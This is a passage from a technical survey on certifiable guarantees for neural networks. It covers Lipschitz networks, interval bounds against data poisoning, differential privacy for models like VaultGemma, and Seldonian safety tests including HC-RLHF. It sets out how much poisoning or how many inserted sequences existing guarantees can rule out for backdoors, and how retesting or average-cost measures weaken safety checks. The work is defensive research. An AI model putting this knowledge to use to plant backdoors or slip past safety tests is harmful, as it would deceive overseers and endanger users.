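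More recent designs handle other kinds of region. *CAffNet* (2026) enforces linear inequalities that can change with the input. It returns the network's answer if it satisfies them and otherwise moves it to a nearby point that does. *Pinet* (2025) projects answers onto convex sets, which include regions with curved edges. *Casper* (2026) covers logical rules about categories, such as "if the first label is A, the second cannot be B".

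It is less clear how much such layers reduce accuracy. Brosowsky and colleagues give no accuracy figures. *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) notes that researchers don't yet understand well how close training comes to the best solution when the final layer changes the network's output a lot.

### 1-Lipschitz networks

A function is 1-Lipschitz if two outputs are never further apart than the inputs that produced them. This property makes a network robust to small changes in its input. Network designers can build it in one layer at a time, because applying one 1-Lipschitz function after another gives a function that is also 1-Lipschitz.

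ReLU is already 1-Lipschitz. For linear layers, designers often use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing any distance. One way to obtain them is the Cayley transform. For a layer with two inputs and two outputs, it turns a single free parameter a into the four weights

(1 − a²)/(1 + a²), 2a/(1 + a²), −2a/(1 + a²), (1 − a²)/(1 + a²).

With a = ½ these are 0.6, 0.8, −0.8 and 0.6. They describe a rotation for every value of a, so gradient descent can change a without breaking the property.

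If a network's list of scores never moves farther than its input, its answers can be certified from the scores alone. Suppose the highest score exceeds the next by m, and the input moves by a distance d. The gap between two scores closes fastest if the higher falls by d/√2 and the lower rises by d/√2, so it shrinks by at most √2 · d. The answer therefore cannot change while d is below m/√2. With top scores of 3.0 and 1.6, for example, no change to the input smaller than about 0.99 can alter the answer. The calculation needs one ordinary evaluation of the network, while branch and bound may search for 1,000 seconds.

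After every training run, this formula gives a valid radius at every input. Training still affects how large the radii are and whether the answers are correct. For example, a network that always gives all classes the same score is also 1-Lipschitz, but its radii are all zero. The guarantee is therefore a property of the hypothesis class, and developers still have to measure each network's accuracy and margins.

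The restriction also lowers accuracy. Melis and colleagues list results for SortNet, which is 1-Lipschitz when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel value, as in the table above. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, its natural accuracy is 54.8%, far below the 91.3% of ordinary training, but its certified accuracy of 40.4% is higher than any in the table. For smaller changes, it does much worse than the best methods in the table, with 67.7% natural and 56.9% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 25.7% and 18.2% on TinyImageNet.

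Most 1-Lipschitz networks have had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, trained versions with 1 to 2 billion on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, and improved certified accuracy by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. An ordinary gradient step would not keep an orthogonal matrix orthogonal, so they multiply the matrix by a slight rotation at each step instead. In exact arithmetic, a matrix that starts orthogonal stays orthogonal throughout training, whatever the data. The proof of this depends on how the training algorithm updates the weights. To save time, they compute most of the rotations approximately, so small errors build up. After each pass through the data, they replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one, which corrects the errors up to rounding.

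Their network avoids the attention mechanism of transformers, because there is no simple way to limit how much attention amplifies changes in its input.

Designers can build a property into a network if a final layer can enforce it on the output, or if each layer can satisfy it and it still holds when the layers are stacked. Such properties include limits on an output, a fixed order among several outputs, logical rules between labels, and limited sensitivity. Designers can also ensure that an output never falls when a chosen input rises, because composing nondecreasing functions gives a nondecreasing function. They can't build in correctness this way, because a layer that enforced the right answer would already need to have it.

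## Limiting how far changed training data can move the result

A 1-Lipschitz network stays 1-Lipschitz whatever the training data contain, but the data still determine its answers, so an attacker can change those answers by tampering with part of the data (data poisoning). *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which poisoning 1% of the training data was enough to force errors on chosen inputs. The paper's method encloses all the parameter values that training could produce if the data changed within stated limits. Differential privacy instead adds noise during training so that no single example has much effect on the probability of any result.

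### Enclosing every reachable parameter value

Suppose an attacker could turn a developer's dataset into any of a large collection of altered datasets. The developer wants to prove that training on any of them returns a network with some property φ. Training on each one separately would take far too long. Abstract Gradient Training instead trains once and keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each step, these intervals contain the parameters of every run that the attacker could have caused. If every network with parameters inside the final intervals has φ, so does every network that training on the altered datasets could produce.

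The idea of running a learner on all altered datasets at once goes back to at least 2020, when Samuel Drews, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni used it for decision trees, which classify an input by a series of simple questions. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) extended it to any model trained with gradients, including with Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent.

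The algorithm starts from the actual starting parameters, as intervals of width zero. It then repeats four operations for every training step:

1. For each example in the batch, it pushes the parameter intervals forward through the network, which gives limits on the output. This is interval bound propagation with uncertain weights as well as uncertain inputs.
2. It pushes the limits backward through the formulas for the gradient, which gives limits on each example's gradient.
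3. It combines these into limits on the average gradient of the batch, allowing for the attacker's changes.
4. It moves the parameter intervals. The new lower limit is the old one minus the step size times the highest possible average gradient, and the new upper limit is the old one minus the step size times the lowest.

The third operation depends on what the attacker can do. If a batch has four examples whose gradients for some parameter are 1, 2, 3 and 6, the average is 3. An attacker who can remove one example can lower the average to 2 by removing the 6, or raise it to about 3.67 by removing the 1. With many parameters, the algorithm picks the worst example to remove for each parameter separately. A real attacker would have to remove the same example for all of them, so the limits are sound but loose.

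An attacker who can replace an example with anything could produce a gradient of any size, so no finite interval would be guaranteed to contain the result. To handle this case, Sosnin and colleagues change the training algorithm to clip every entry of each example's gradient to between −κ and κ. With κ = 5, the four gradients become 1, 2, 3 and 5, which average 2.75, and replacing one example gives an average between 0.25 and 3.75. The guarantee applies only to training with clipping.

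In theory, a training step with simple intervals takes about four times the computation of an ordinary one, but Sosnin and colleagues report an overhead of less than a factor of two in practice.

### Why the intervals keep growing

Suppose a model has one weight w that starts at 0, and it is trained with the loss (w − y)²/2 and a step size of 0.1. An attacker can set the label y anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2. The gradient is w − y, so the first step gives w = 0.1y, which lies between 0.08 and 0.12. For the second step, interval arithmetic places the gradient between 0.08 − 1.2 = −1.12 and 0.12 − 0.8 = −0.68. Subtracting a tenth of the gradient from w gives a lower limit of 0.08 + 0.068 = 0.148 and an upper limit of 0.12 + 0.112 = 0.232.

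The true range is narrower. After two steps w equals 0.1y − 0.1(0.1y − y) = 0.19y, which lies between 0.152 and 0.228.

As with x − x, the excess arises because interval arithmetic lets the two copies of w in the update w − 0.1(w − y) take different values. To reach 0.232, the first copy would have to be 0.12 and the second 0.08. Ignoring the fact that both steps use the same label does not add to the excess here, because w would stay between 0.152 and 0.228 even if the attacker chose a new label at each step.

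The error compounds over training. Each step pulls w towards y, so a true range of width W becomes 0.9W + 0.04 wide, and the true width never exceeds 0.4. A computed range of width W becomes 1.1W + 0.04 wide, so the computed width grows without limit. After 10 steps, the true width is 0.26 and the computed width is 0.64. After 50 steps, they are 0.40 and about 47.

Writing the update in this example as 0.9w + 0.1y makes the intervals exact, because w then appears only once. In a network, each gradient depends on weights in many layers, and the copies of a weight cannot be merged this easily.

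Mixed-integer programming keeps track of these dependencies but requires much more computation. It writes the training steps as a system of equations and inequalities, with yes-or-no variables for choices such as whether the attacker alters a particular example. A solver then searches for the lowest and highest values that each parameter can reach. Sosnin and colleagues compared the methods on "half-moons", an artificial dataset of points in two interlocking crescents. They trained a classifier with 10 parameters on 128 points for 14 steps, and let the attacker flip one label.

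| Method | Total width of the parameter intervals | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2 seconds |
| Linear programming, all steps together | 207.7 | 3 minutes |
| Mixed-integer programming, one step at a time | 198.5 | 5 minutes |
| Mixed-integer programming, all steps together | 15.3 | 54 minutes |

Most of the gain came from treating all the training steps as one problem. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses a similar solver but bounds each step separately, which keeps the problems smaller.

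For an attack this small, a simpler way to get the exact answer is to train 128 more models, one for each label the attacker could flip. Sosnin and colleagues did this as a check and found that, for every parameter, some flip reached the computed limit. This soon becomes impossible with more flips, since ten flips among 128 labels allow more than 200 trillion datasets.

### What the experiments certified

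A prediction is certified stable if every network inside the final intervals gives the same answer, and certified correct if that answer is also right. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs with a certified correct prediction.

For their larger experiments, Sosnin and colleagues used only intervals. In one, they trained a small convolutional network to tell normal retinal scans from abnormal ones, but left out drusen, a rare kind of abnormality. They then trained just the final layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them with drusen. The certified accuracy stayed above the network's accuracy before this extra training unless an attacker could mislabel at least 600 scans per batch. The guarantee was weaker against an attacker who could change the images, since altering the pixels of about 500 scans by slightly more than 0.02 was enough to push the certified accuracy below that level.

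Backdoors were even harder to rule out, because the attacker can alter the test image as well as the training data. Even without poisoning, changes of 0.009 to the test images reduced certified accuracy to below 50%.

One network, with a single hidden layer of 50 units, was trained on about two million records to predict household electricity use. The method gave informative limits on its average error even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 examples in each batch. The limits were looser for wider or deeper networks and tighter for larger batches, where a fixed number of altered examples makes up a smaller share of the batch. In a steering task for self-driving cars, Sosnin and colleagues again trained only the last few layers, and the limits on the error depended strongly on how far the attacker could shift the labels.

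All of these training runs were short, for the reason shown in the toy example. None made more than three passes through the data, and the classifier for handwritten digits took only three gradient steps in total. Sosnin and colleagues say that meaningful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes.

The guarantees also assume fixed starting parameters, data order and settings such as the step size. They cover an enormous number of runs, but every run uses the same r and a dataset near S. A developer who changes the seed has to compute the intervals again.

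A defender usually has only the dataset that the attacker may already have altered. The certificate is still useful, because if the attacker replaced at most n examples, then replacing at most n examples in the altered dataset would restore the clean one. So if a prediction is certified to stay the same under any n or fewer replacements in the altered dataset, training on the clean data would have given the same prediction.

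### Exact answers for very small models

Like bound propagation on a finished network, these interval methods are sound but incomplete. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, developed a complete method for very small models. They put the attacker's choices, every training step and the final test into a single optimisation problem. When the solver finishes, it returns the most damaging attack and a proof that no other attack is worse. No earlier method was both sound and complete for ordinary gradient training.

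The models were all linear, and the largest dataset had 320 training examples. On the half-moons dataset with 100 training points, the solver finished within an hour only when the attacker could flip at most five labels. With more flips allowed, the unfinished search still gave a valid limit on the damage. Existing incomplete methods certified 0% of the test points in all of these experiments.

Researchers can also use the exact method to study attacks. On a dataset about the progression of diabetes, the solver found a way to change 50 of the 320 labels so that the training loss kept swinging up and down instead of settling. As with the interval method, each result holds for one random seed.

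### Voting among models trained on separate data

Deep partition aggregation, which Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi published in 2020, gives stronger certificates without any analysis of gradient descent. The developer splits the dataset into separate parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. If the split doesn't depend on the labels, flipping a label changes the training data of only one model.

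Suppose 2,000 of 3,000 models vote that an image shows a 7, and the other 1,000 vote for a 1. In the worst case, each flipped label moves one vote from 7 to 1. After 499 flips, 7 still has 1,501 votes against 1,499, so flipping 499 labels cannot change the answer. The argument holds for any learner, as long as each model depends only on its own part of the data.

Sosnin and colleagues compared their results on handwritten digits with published results for an ensemble of 3,000 models. The ensemble had higher certified accuracy at every number of flipped labels they considered. However, it took about 20 hours to train and needs 3,000 times as much memory as one model, while Abstract Gradient Training computed its limits in seconds. Each model in the ensemble also learns from a small fraction of the data, which would be a serious handicap for a language model.

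### Differential privacy

Differential privacy doesn't enclose the possible parameters, and usually they could take any value at all. It limits how much their probabilities can change. A training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets S and S′ that differ in one example and every set E of possible results,

Pr[A(S, r) is in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(S′, r) is in E] + δ.

The probability is over the random choices r alone. Since S and S′ can trade places, the inequality limits decreases as well as increases.

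For example, suppose a survey program asks one person a yes-or-no question, then reports the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. It reports "yes" with probability 3/4 if the true answer is yes and 1/4 if it is no. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, and so do the probabilities of reporting "no", so the program satisfies the definition with e^ε = 3, or ε ≈ 1.1, and δ = 0.

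Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, shows what the definition means for training. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, state a guarantee with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. It compares training with and without any one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Let E be the set of all networks that reproduce a certain phone number. If training without the sequence that contains the number ends in E with a probability of one in a million, then training with it ends in E with a probability of at most

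e² × 0.000001 + 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000074,

or about 7.4 in a million. E could equally be the set of all networks with a particular backdoor, or any other set that depends only on the finished network.

The term δ needs to be very small, because the definition allows complete failure with probability δ. For example, a program satisfies the definition if it publishes its entire dataset with probability δ and otherwise reveals nothing. VaultGemma's training data contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. A program that published each sequence independently with probability 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would also satisfy VaultGemma's guarantee, and would publish 1.4 sequences on average. VaultGemma's training algorithm does not work like this, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule it out.

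### Clipping and noise

DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for private training, changes gradient descent in three ways. Each example enters a batch at random, with the same small probability. The program computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and shrinks any gradient longer than a limit C. It then sums the gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum.

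After clipping, one example can move the sum by at most C, and the noise makes such a shift hard to detect. The proof uses no other fact about the gradients, so it covers any architecture, loss function and dataset. Unlike interval bounds, the privacy guarantee doesn't become looser when training takes an unpredictable path. Each step still weakens the guarantee a little, and the effect adds up over training. Choosing batches at random limits the total, because an observer can't know which steps used a given example. On average, each of VaultGemma's sequences was used in about four of the 100,000 steps.

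Private training works best with very large batches. VaultGemma's noise had σ = 0.614 for each of a billion parameters, so the noise vector's length was about 0.614 × √10⁹ ≈ 19,400, in units of C. A batch contained about 518,000 sequences, so the sum of their gradients could in principle be 27 times as long as the noise. With a batch of 5,000 and the same σ, the noise would be almost four times as long as the longest possible sum. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025) gives this reliance on large batches as one reason the largest privately trained models at the time had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

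### What the inequality implies for groups, poisoning and new data

If two datasets differ in k examples, one can apply the inequality k times in a row. An outcome with probability p on the first dataset then has a probability of at most

e^(kε) · p + δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

on the second. This is a guarantee against poisoning, because it limits the chance that k malicious examples cause any particular outcome. But it weakens quickly. With VaultGemma's numbers, if a backdoor would arise by chance in one run in a million, an attacker who adds six sequences can raise its probability to at most 16%. With seven sequences the formula gives more than 100%. That does not mean that seven sequences are enough for an attack, only that the theorem no longer excludes it. Replacing a sequence counts as two changes, since the attacker removes the old one and adds a new one.

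The same arithmetic applies to the privacy of a document. Sinha and colleagues sampled some documents up to seven times when assembling the training data, and the guarantee treats the copies as unrelated. If a document has seven copies in seven sequences, the guarantee gives it almost no protection against a one-in-a-million disclosure. Most sources were sampled less, with fewer than three copies per document. The guarantee is also weaker for long documents, because they span several sequences.

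Differential privacy also limits how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. The proof uses the same exchange of examples as the stability bound. If ε and δ hold for replacing one example, the exchange changes the probability of an error by at most the factor e^ε and the term δ. For independent examples from one source, on average over datasets and runs,

error on new data ≤ e^ε · error on the training data + δ.

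For a training error of 5% and a negligible δ, the limit is 5.5% with ε = 0.1 and 37% with ε = 2. VaultGemma's ε is 2 for adding or removing a sequence, and therefore 4 for replacing one. Since e⁴ is about 55, the limit is then below 100% only if the training error is under 1.8%, which is far lower than next-token prediction can achieve. A privacy guarantee that is good by the field's standards can therefore be too weak to give a useful generalisation bound.

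### Forgetting data on request

Privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR give people a right to have their data deleted, which can extend to models that learned from the data. Exact unlearning requires the same result as retraining without the deleted examples. Certified unlearning requires only a proof that the updated model's distribution is close to that of a retrained model, usually as measured by an inequality like the one that defines differential privacy.

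A differentially private procedure meets this weaker requirement without any update, because a model trained with an example already has almost the same distribution as one trained without it. But the guarantee gets weaker as more people ask for deletion, and the noise it adds lowers accuracy even if nobody asks. SISA avoids the noise by training separate models on separate shards of the data, so only the models trained on the deleted example need retraining. This can also reduce accuracy, because each model learns from less data.

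Abstract Gradient Training can prove that particular predictions would stay the same if up to n training examples were removed. A company would compute intervals that contain the parameters after any such removal, then use them to check each prediction before releasing it. Sosnin and colleagues suggest that if all the predictions are certified stable, the system could stay online while fewer than n deletion requests accumulate. The parameters would still depend on the deleted examples during that time, and Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee meets neither the exact nor the approximate definition of unlearning.

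### A verified source of noise

The proof for DP-SGD assumes noise with exactly the right distribution, which ordinary software doesn't provide. Rounding can make a noisy result possible with one dataset and impossible with its neighbour, so an attacker who sees that result can tell which dataset it came from. This has led to serious breaches in real systems.

de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues (2024), in *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy*, built SampCert to address this problem. It consists of more than 12,000 lines of Lean, and its developers include Tristan, Tassarotti and Albarghouthi. They proved that two programs draw noise with exactly the probabilities of the discrete Laplace and discrete Gaussian distributions, which are versions of the usual noise distributions for whole numbers. Both programs work with exact fractions, so they make no rounding errors.

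SampCert also contains the general theory, including proofs that the privacy losses of two computations add up and that anything computed from a private result reveals no more than the result itself. Because of the second fact, the owner of a privately trained network can publish its parameters and let people query it as often as they like.

SampCert's programs can run, unlike the Lean definitions of Q-learning and the stump learner. A translator turns them into ordinary code, which Amazon Web Services uses in its privacy products. The translated Gaussian generator was faster than an established unverified one. Since the proofs cover the exact programs, the developers could optimise them without risking a privacy leak.

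Besides adding the correct noise, a private training program must clip every gradient, choose batches at random in the way the proof assumes, and correctly track the total privacy loss. Google used the JAX-Privacy library for VaultGemma's clipping and noise. According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), the parts of private training need to fit together tightly, but existing training software often connects them only loosely. This makes differential privacy difficult to implement correctly and difficult for an auditor to verify.

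### The cost in quality

When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, Google Research's *VaultGemma* described it as the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Sinha's *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (June 2026) still presented it as the proof that private training works at production scale. The table compares VaultGemma with a newer Google model of the same size and with GPT-2, from 2019.

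| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Privacy probably explains only part of the gap to Gemma 3, because VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and older training recipe. Sinha and colleagues estimate that models trained privately in 2025 were about as useful as non-private models from five years earlier.

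In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorisation in a test by Sinha and colleagues. They gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It never did, even approximately, while every other Gemma model reproduced some of the text.

Many developers add a privacy guarantee only when they fine-tune an existing model. Google has fine-tuned models with several billion parameters this way. The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data, and the base model may already have memorised sensitive text.

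Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, measured how private fine-tuning affects factual accuracy. They fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles, some of which covered AI products that appeared after the model's original training. The fine-tuned models then wrote articles on the same topics, and another language model checked the individual claims. For the AI topics, 37.7% of the claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε = 16 and 31.6% with ε = 8. The original model scored 32.9%, so fine-tuning with ε = 8 produced no measurable gain on these topics. The difference between ordinary fine-tuning and ε = 16 was statistically significant for a larger set of science articles but not for the AI articles.

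The private models also made false claims instead of simply omitting what they had not learned. Ramesh and colleagues attribute this to the noise, which spreads the model's probabilities over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A private model learned a fact only if it occurred several times in the training data. Some effect like this is unavoidable, because a guarantee that hides any single example also hides a fact that appears in only one example.

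These losses occurred even though the guarantees were weak. With ε = 8, one example can make an outcome up to about 3,000 times as likely. With ε = 16, the factor is almost 9 million, so a single sequence of text could turn a one-in-a-million outcome into a certainty without violating the guarantee.

### Near one dataset, or for every dataset

Abstract Gradient Training gives a deterministic guarantee. If a prediction is certified stable, no permitted change to the data can alter it. But the proof covers only datasets near S and one random seed, and the developer doesn't know how strong the guarantee is until the intervals have been computed. With differential privacy, the developer can fix ε and δ before training starts, and the guarantee holds for any training examples. That guarantee is about probabilities, however, so it can't show that an attacker had no influence on a particular trained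 network.

Intervals and DP-SGD also differ in how many changed examples they can handle. For the retinal scans, intervals gave useful guarantees against hundreds of wrong labels per batch, but only because training was short and confined to one layer. DP-SGD works for a billion parameters and 100,000 steps, but at ε = 2 it offers almost no protection once a handful of examples have changed.

Sosnin and colleagues combine the two methods in private prediction, where they train a yes-or-no classifier without noise and add noise to each answer instead. The amount of noise depends on how much one person's data could affect the answer. The usual method sets this sensitivity to 1, as if one person's data could always reverse the answer. If the intervals prove that replacing any n examples would not change an answer, the sensitivity can be lowered to e^(−εn/6), which is about 0.007 for ε = 2 and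 n = 15. In experiments on film reviews and artificial data, the classifiers stayed close to their noise-free accuracy at values of ε up to ten times smaller than the usual method needs. But every answer uses up privacy, so a hundred answers with ε = 2 can add up to a total ε of 200, whereas a network trained with DP-SGD can answer any number of questions without any further loss of privacy.

Neither guarantee implies that the network is any good. A procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same useless network has ε = 0, and all of its predictions are certified stable. Both methods also limit the influence of only a small number of examples. If harmful text makes up a large share of the dataset, a network can learn to imitate it without violating either guarantee.

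## Training that ends in a safety test and may return nothing

A training procedure can end by testing the network it has produced, and return nothing if the network fails. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) developed this approach in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*. They named such procedures Seldonian algorithms, after Hari Seldon, the mathematician in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories.

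The user supplies a function g, which is positive for any model that behaves unacceptably, and a failure probability δ. The designer of the algorithm has to guarantee that

Pr[g(A(S, r)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ,

where the probability is over both the dataset S and the random choices r.

Accuracy alone doesn't prevent unacceptable behaviour. In an example by Thomas and colleagues, a program predicts job applicants' ability from the quality of their résumés. Average ability is 1 in the first group of applicants and −1 in the second, and résumé quality equals ability plus random noise. With the noise they chose, the most accurate prediction is two thirds of résumé quality. This prediction averages 1/3 too low for the first group and 1/3 too high for the second. More data would not help, because the most accurate predictor is biased.

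### Why the proof works for any optimiser

A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

1. It splits the data at random into two parts.
2. It trains a candidate model on the first part.
3. It runs the candidate on the second part and computes an upper limit on g that is correct with probability at least 1 − δ.
4. If this limit is zero or less, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

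Suppose a model is acceptable if it breaks some rule in at most 2% of cases, and the second part contains 10,000 cases. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality adds about 1.22 percentage points to the measured rate. The candidate passes if it breaks the rule at most 77 times, since 0.77% + 1.22% is just under 2%.

The proof of the guarantee concerns candidates with g above zero. The algorithm returns such a candidate only if the computed limit is zero or less, and therefore below the true value of g. For any fixed candidate, the limit falls below the true value with probability at most δ. The candidate was fixed before the algorithm used the second part of the data, so the same bound holds whichever candidate training produced.

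The proof relies only on the test and the fact that training didn't use the test data. It therefore holds for gradient descent on a network of any size, for random guessing, and even for a candidate supplied by an attacker who has not seen the test data. This is why the method avoids the difficulties that make interval bounds on training so loose.

Training still determines how often the algorithm returns a model. With the numbers above, a candidate that breaks the rule in 1% of cases is acceptable, but it passes only about 1% of the time, partly because Hoeffding's inequality is loose for rare events. An exact calculation for yes-or-no outcomes would allow about 176 violations instead of 77, and this candidate would almost always pass. Thomas and colleagues use the first part of the data to predict which candidates will pass, and choose the most accurate of those.

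"No Solution Found" counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that always returns it satisfies the guarantee. Thomas and colleagues consider the approach most suitable where an existing system can stay in use if the algorithm finds nothing better. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety*, a web page about this research, points out that the algorithm must be able to return "No Solution Found" because users may supply too little data or ask for something impossible. For example, several common definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

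The guarantee limits how often a run returns an unacceptable model, but not the share of returned models that are unacceptable. If every candidate breaks the rule slightly more than 2% of the time, the test rejects at least 95% of them, but every model it passes is unacceptable.

### Grades and insulin

In *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a gap of about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. Two Seldonian versions of linear regression kept the gap within the chosen limit of 0.05.

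In a second experiment, the Seldonian algorithm adjusted insulin doses for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The constraint was that a new dosing rule must not make low blood sugar more common than under the existing rule. Over 200 trials, the algorithm never broke this constraint, and it found better rules with one to five months of data. A similar algorithm without the safety test often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised low blood sugar.

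As UMass Amherst explains, a user of this algorithm only needs to look at blood sugar records and mark the levels that are too low. The user doesn't need to know which dosing rules are dangerous.

Both experiments used Student's t-test, which gives tighter limits than Hoeffding's inequality but assumes that the average of the measurements follows a normal distribution. Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such assumptions quasi-Seldonian, because the assumption is usually only approximately true, which makes the stated failure probability approximate too.

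### How many cases a rare failure takes

If a model breaks a rule with probability p in each case, it gets through n independent cases without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to δ gives the upper limit on p, at confidence 1 − δ, after a test with no violations. For δ = 0.05, the limit is about 3/n. The table shows how many cases are needed to certify different limits when the test finds no violations.

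| Limit on the violation rate | Cases needed, exact calculation | Cases needed, Hoeffding's inequality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1.5 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1.5 billion billion |

Testing three billion cases at one second each would take one machine 95 years. A person or program must also judge correctly whether each case is a violation. If the judge misses half of all violations, the measured violation rate will be half the true rate.

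The model also has to be much safer than the limit to pass reliably. If it fails once in two billion cases, it gets through three billion without a failure only 22% of the time. For a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate has to be about 58 times lower than the limit.

Any statistical test that uses only random cases and their outcomes needs at least about three billion cases to rule out a failure rate of one in a billion with 95% confidence. With fewer cases, a model that fails at that rate has more than a 5% chance of showing no failures, in which case its results would be identical to those of a perfect model.

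### Trying again after a failed test

A developer whose candidate fails will want to change something and retrain. If the developer repeats this until a candidate passes, testing each one on the same data, the probability of accepting an unacceptable candidate can rise from δ to kδ after k attempts. With δ = 0.05, the guarantee may be worthless after 20 attempts. Using fresh test data for each attempt barely helps, because every attempt is another chance for an unacceptable candidate to pass by luck. Ten independent tests with δ = 0.05 can pass at least one unacceptable candidate with a probability of up to 40%.

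The limit of kδ on a reused test set also assumes that the developer learns only that a candidate failed. If the developer sees which cases went wrong and adjusts the training, the next candidate depends on the test data. Thomas and colleagues show that when an algorithm may choose any model that looks safe on the data, the failure probability can reach the smaller of 1 and δ times the number of possible models, which is enormous for a neural network.

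A developer who plans for several attempts can preserve the guarantee by splitting δ among them, using a union bound. For 100 attempts and 10,000 test cases, this raises Hoeffding's allowance only from 0.012 to 0.019. If the number of attempts is unknown, the shares can be δ/2, δ/4 and so on. Either way, if test results influence later training, each attempt needs new test data.

In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) train neural networks to control simulated robots. Their program optimises a network on a small set of scenarios, each with its own starting position and disturbances. It then tests the network on new random scenarios, adds any scenarios it fails to the training set, and tries again. It stops when a network passes a whole test. If the computing budget runs out first, it returns nothing.

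According to their theorem, we can be 99% confident that the returned network fails in at most 1% of scenarios. A failure means breaking a safety rule or earning less than a stated minimum reward. The proof considers only the final test and doesn't correct for earlier ones. If each test had a 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 50 tests could be about 40%. In practice, however, each successful network passed well over 1,000 scenarios in a row. A network that fails more than 1% of the time would do that with a probability below 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%, so the stated confidence would still hold after more than 200 attempts.

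| Simulated robot | Guaranteed minimum reward | Best average reward of other methods | Processor-hours for SMC-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 12,240 | 11,888 | 10,911 |
| Ant | 6,505 | 10,133 | 5,754 |
| Walker2d | 6,482 | 7,397 | 3,205 |
| Hopper | 3,763 | 4,104 | 2,891 |

The comparison understates SMC-ES because it compares its minimum with the other methods' averages. The other methods need only about 4 to 20 hours on one graphics processor, but they provide no guarantee. Curcio and colleagues ran the same test on 25 published networks, checking only for safety, and 19 failed.

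They also write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its starting position. The certificate is weaker than that claim, since it allows falls in up to 1% of scenarios. It also applies only to the simulator, where new test cases are easy to generate and a program can recognise every fall.

### Language models and a learned measure of harm

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian scheme to language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people prefer. The paper's version, HC-RLHF, uses two models trained on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. A reward model scores helpfulness and a cost model scores harm. Training maximises the average reward while keeping the average cost below a threshold τ, with a safety margin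 that makes the language model more likely to pass the final test. That test uses 4,000 held-out prompts and δ = 0.1.

They trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. To measure the failure rate, they ran the whole procedure 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training prompts each time. All 30 candidates passed the test, and all were safe according to the cost model on a larger dataset. Thirty independent successes would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support δ = 0.1. But no candidate was unsafe by this measure, so the experiment does not show that the test would reject an unsafe one.

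Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without a final test, as the threshold was lowered in steps from 0 to −12. Both produced safe models at 0, −4 and −7, but only HC-RLHF did so at −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single run. The safety margin did not seem to make the answers less helpful. A GPT-4 model rated the HC-RLHF version of a Llama model more helpful than the Safe RLHF version on 55 of 100 prompts and less helpful on 30. For harmlessness, the figures were 46 and 29.

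The guarantee covers only the average score from the cost model, which is a weak definition of safety. Nine answers that score −10 and one that scores 50 average −4, which is below a threshold of 0. The threshold's meaning is also unclear, because the cost model learns only from the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to every score would fit the comparisons equally well. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the scores of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out.

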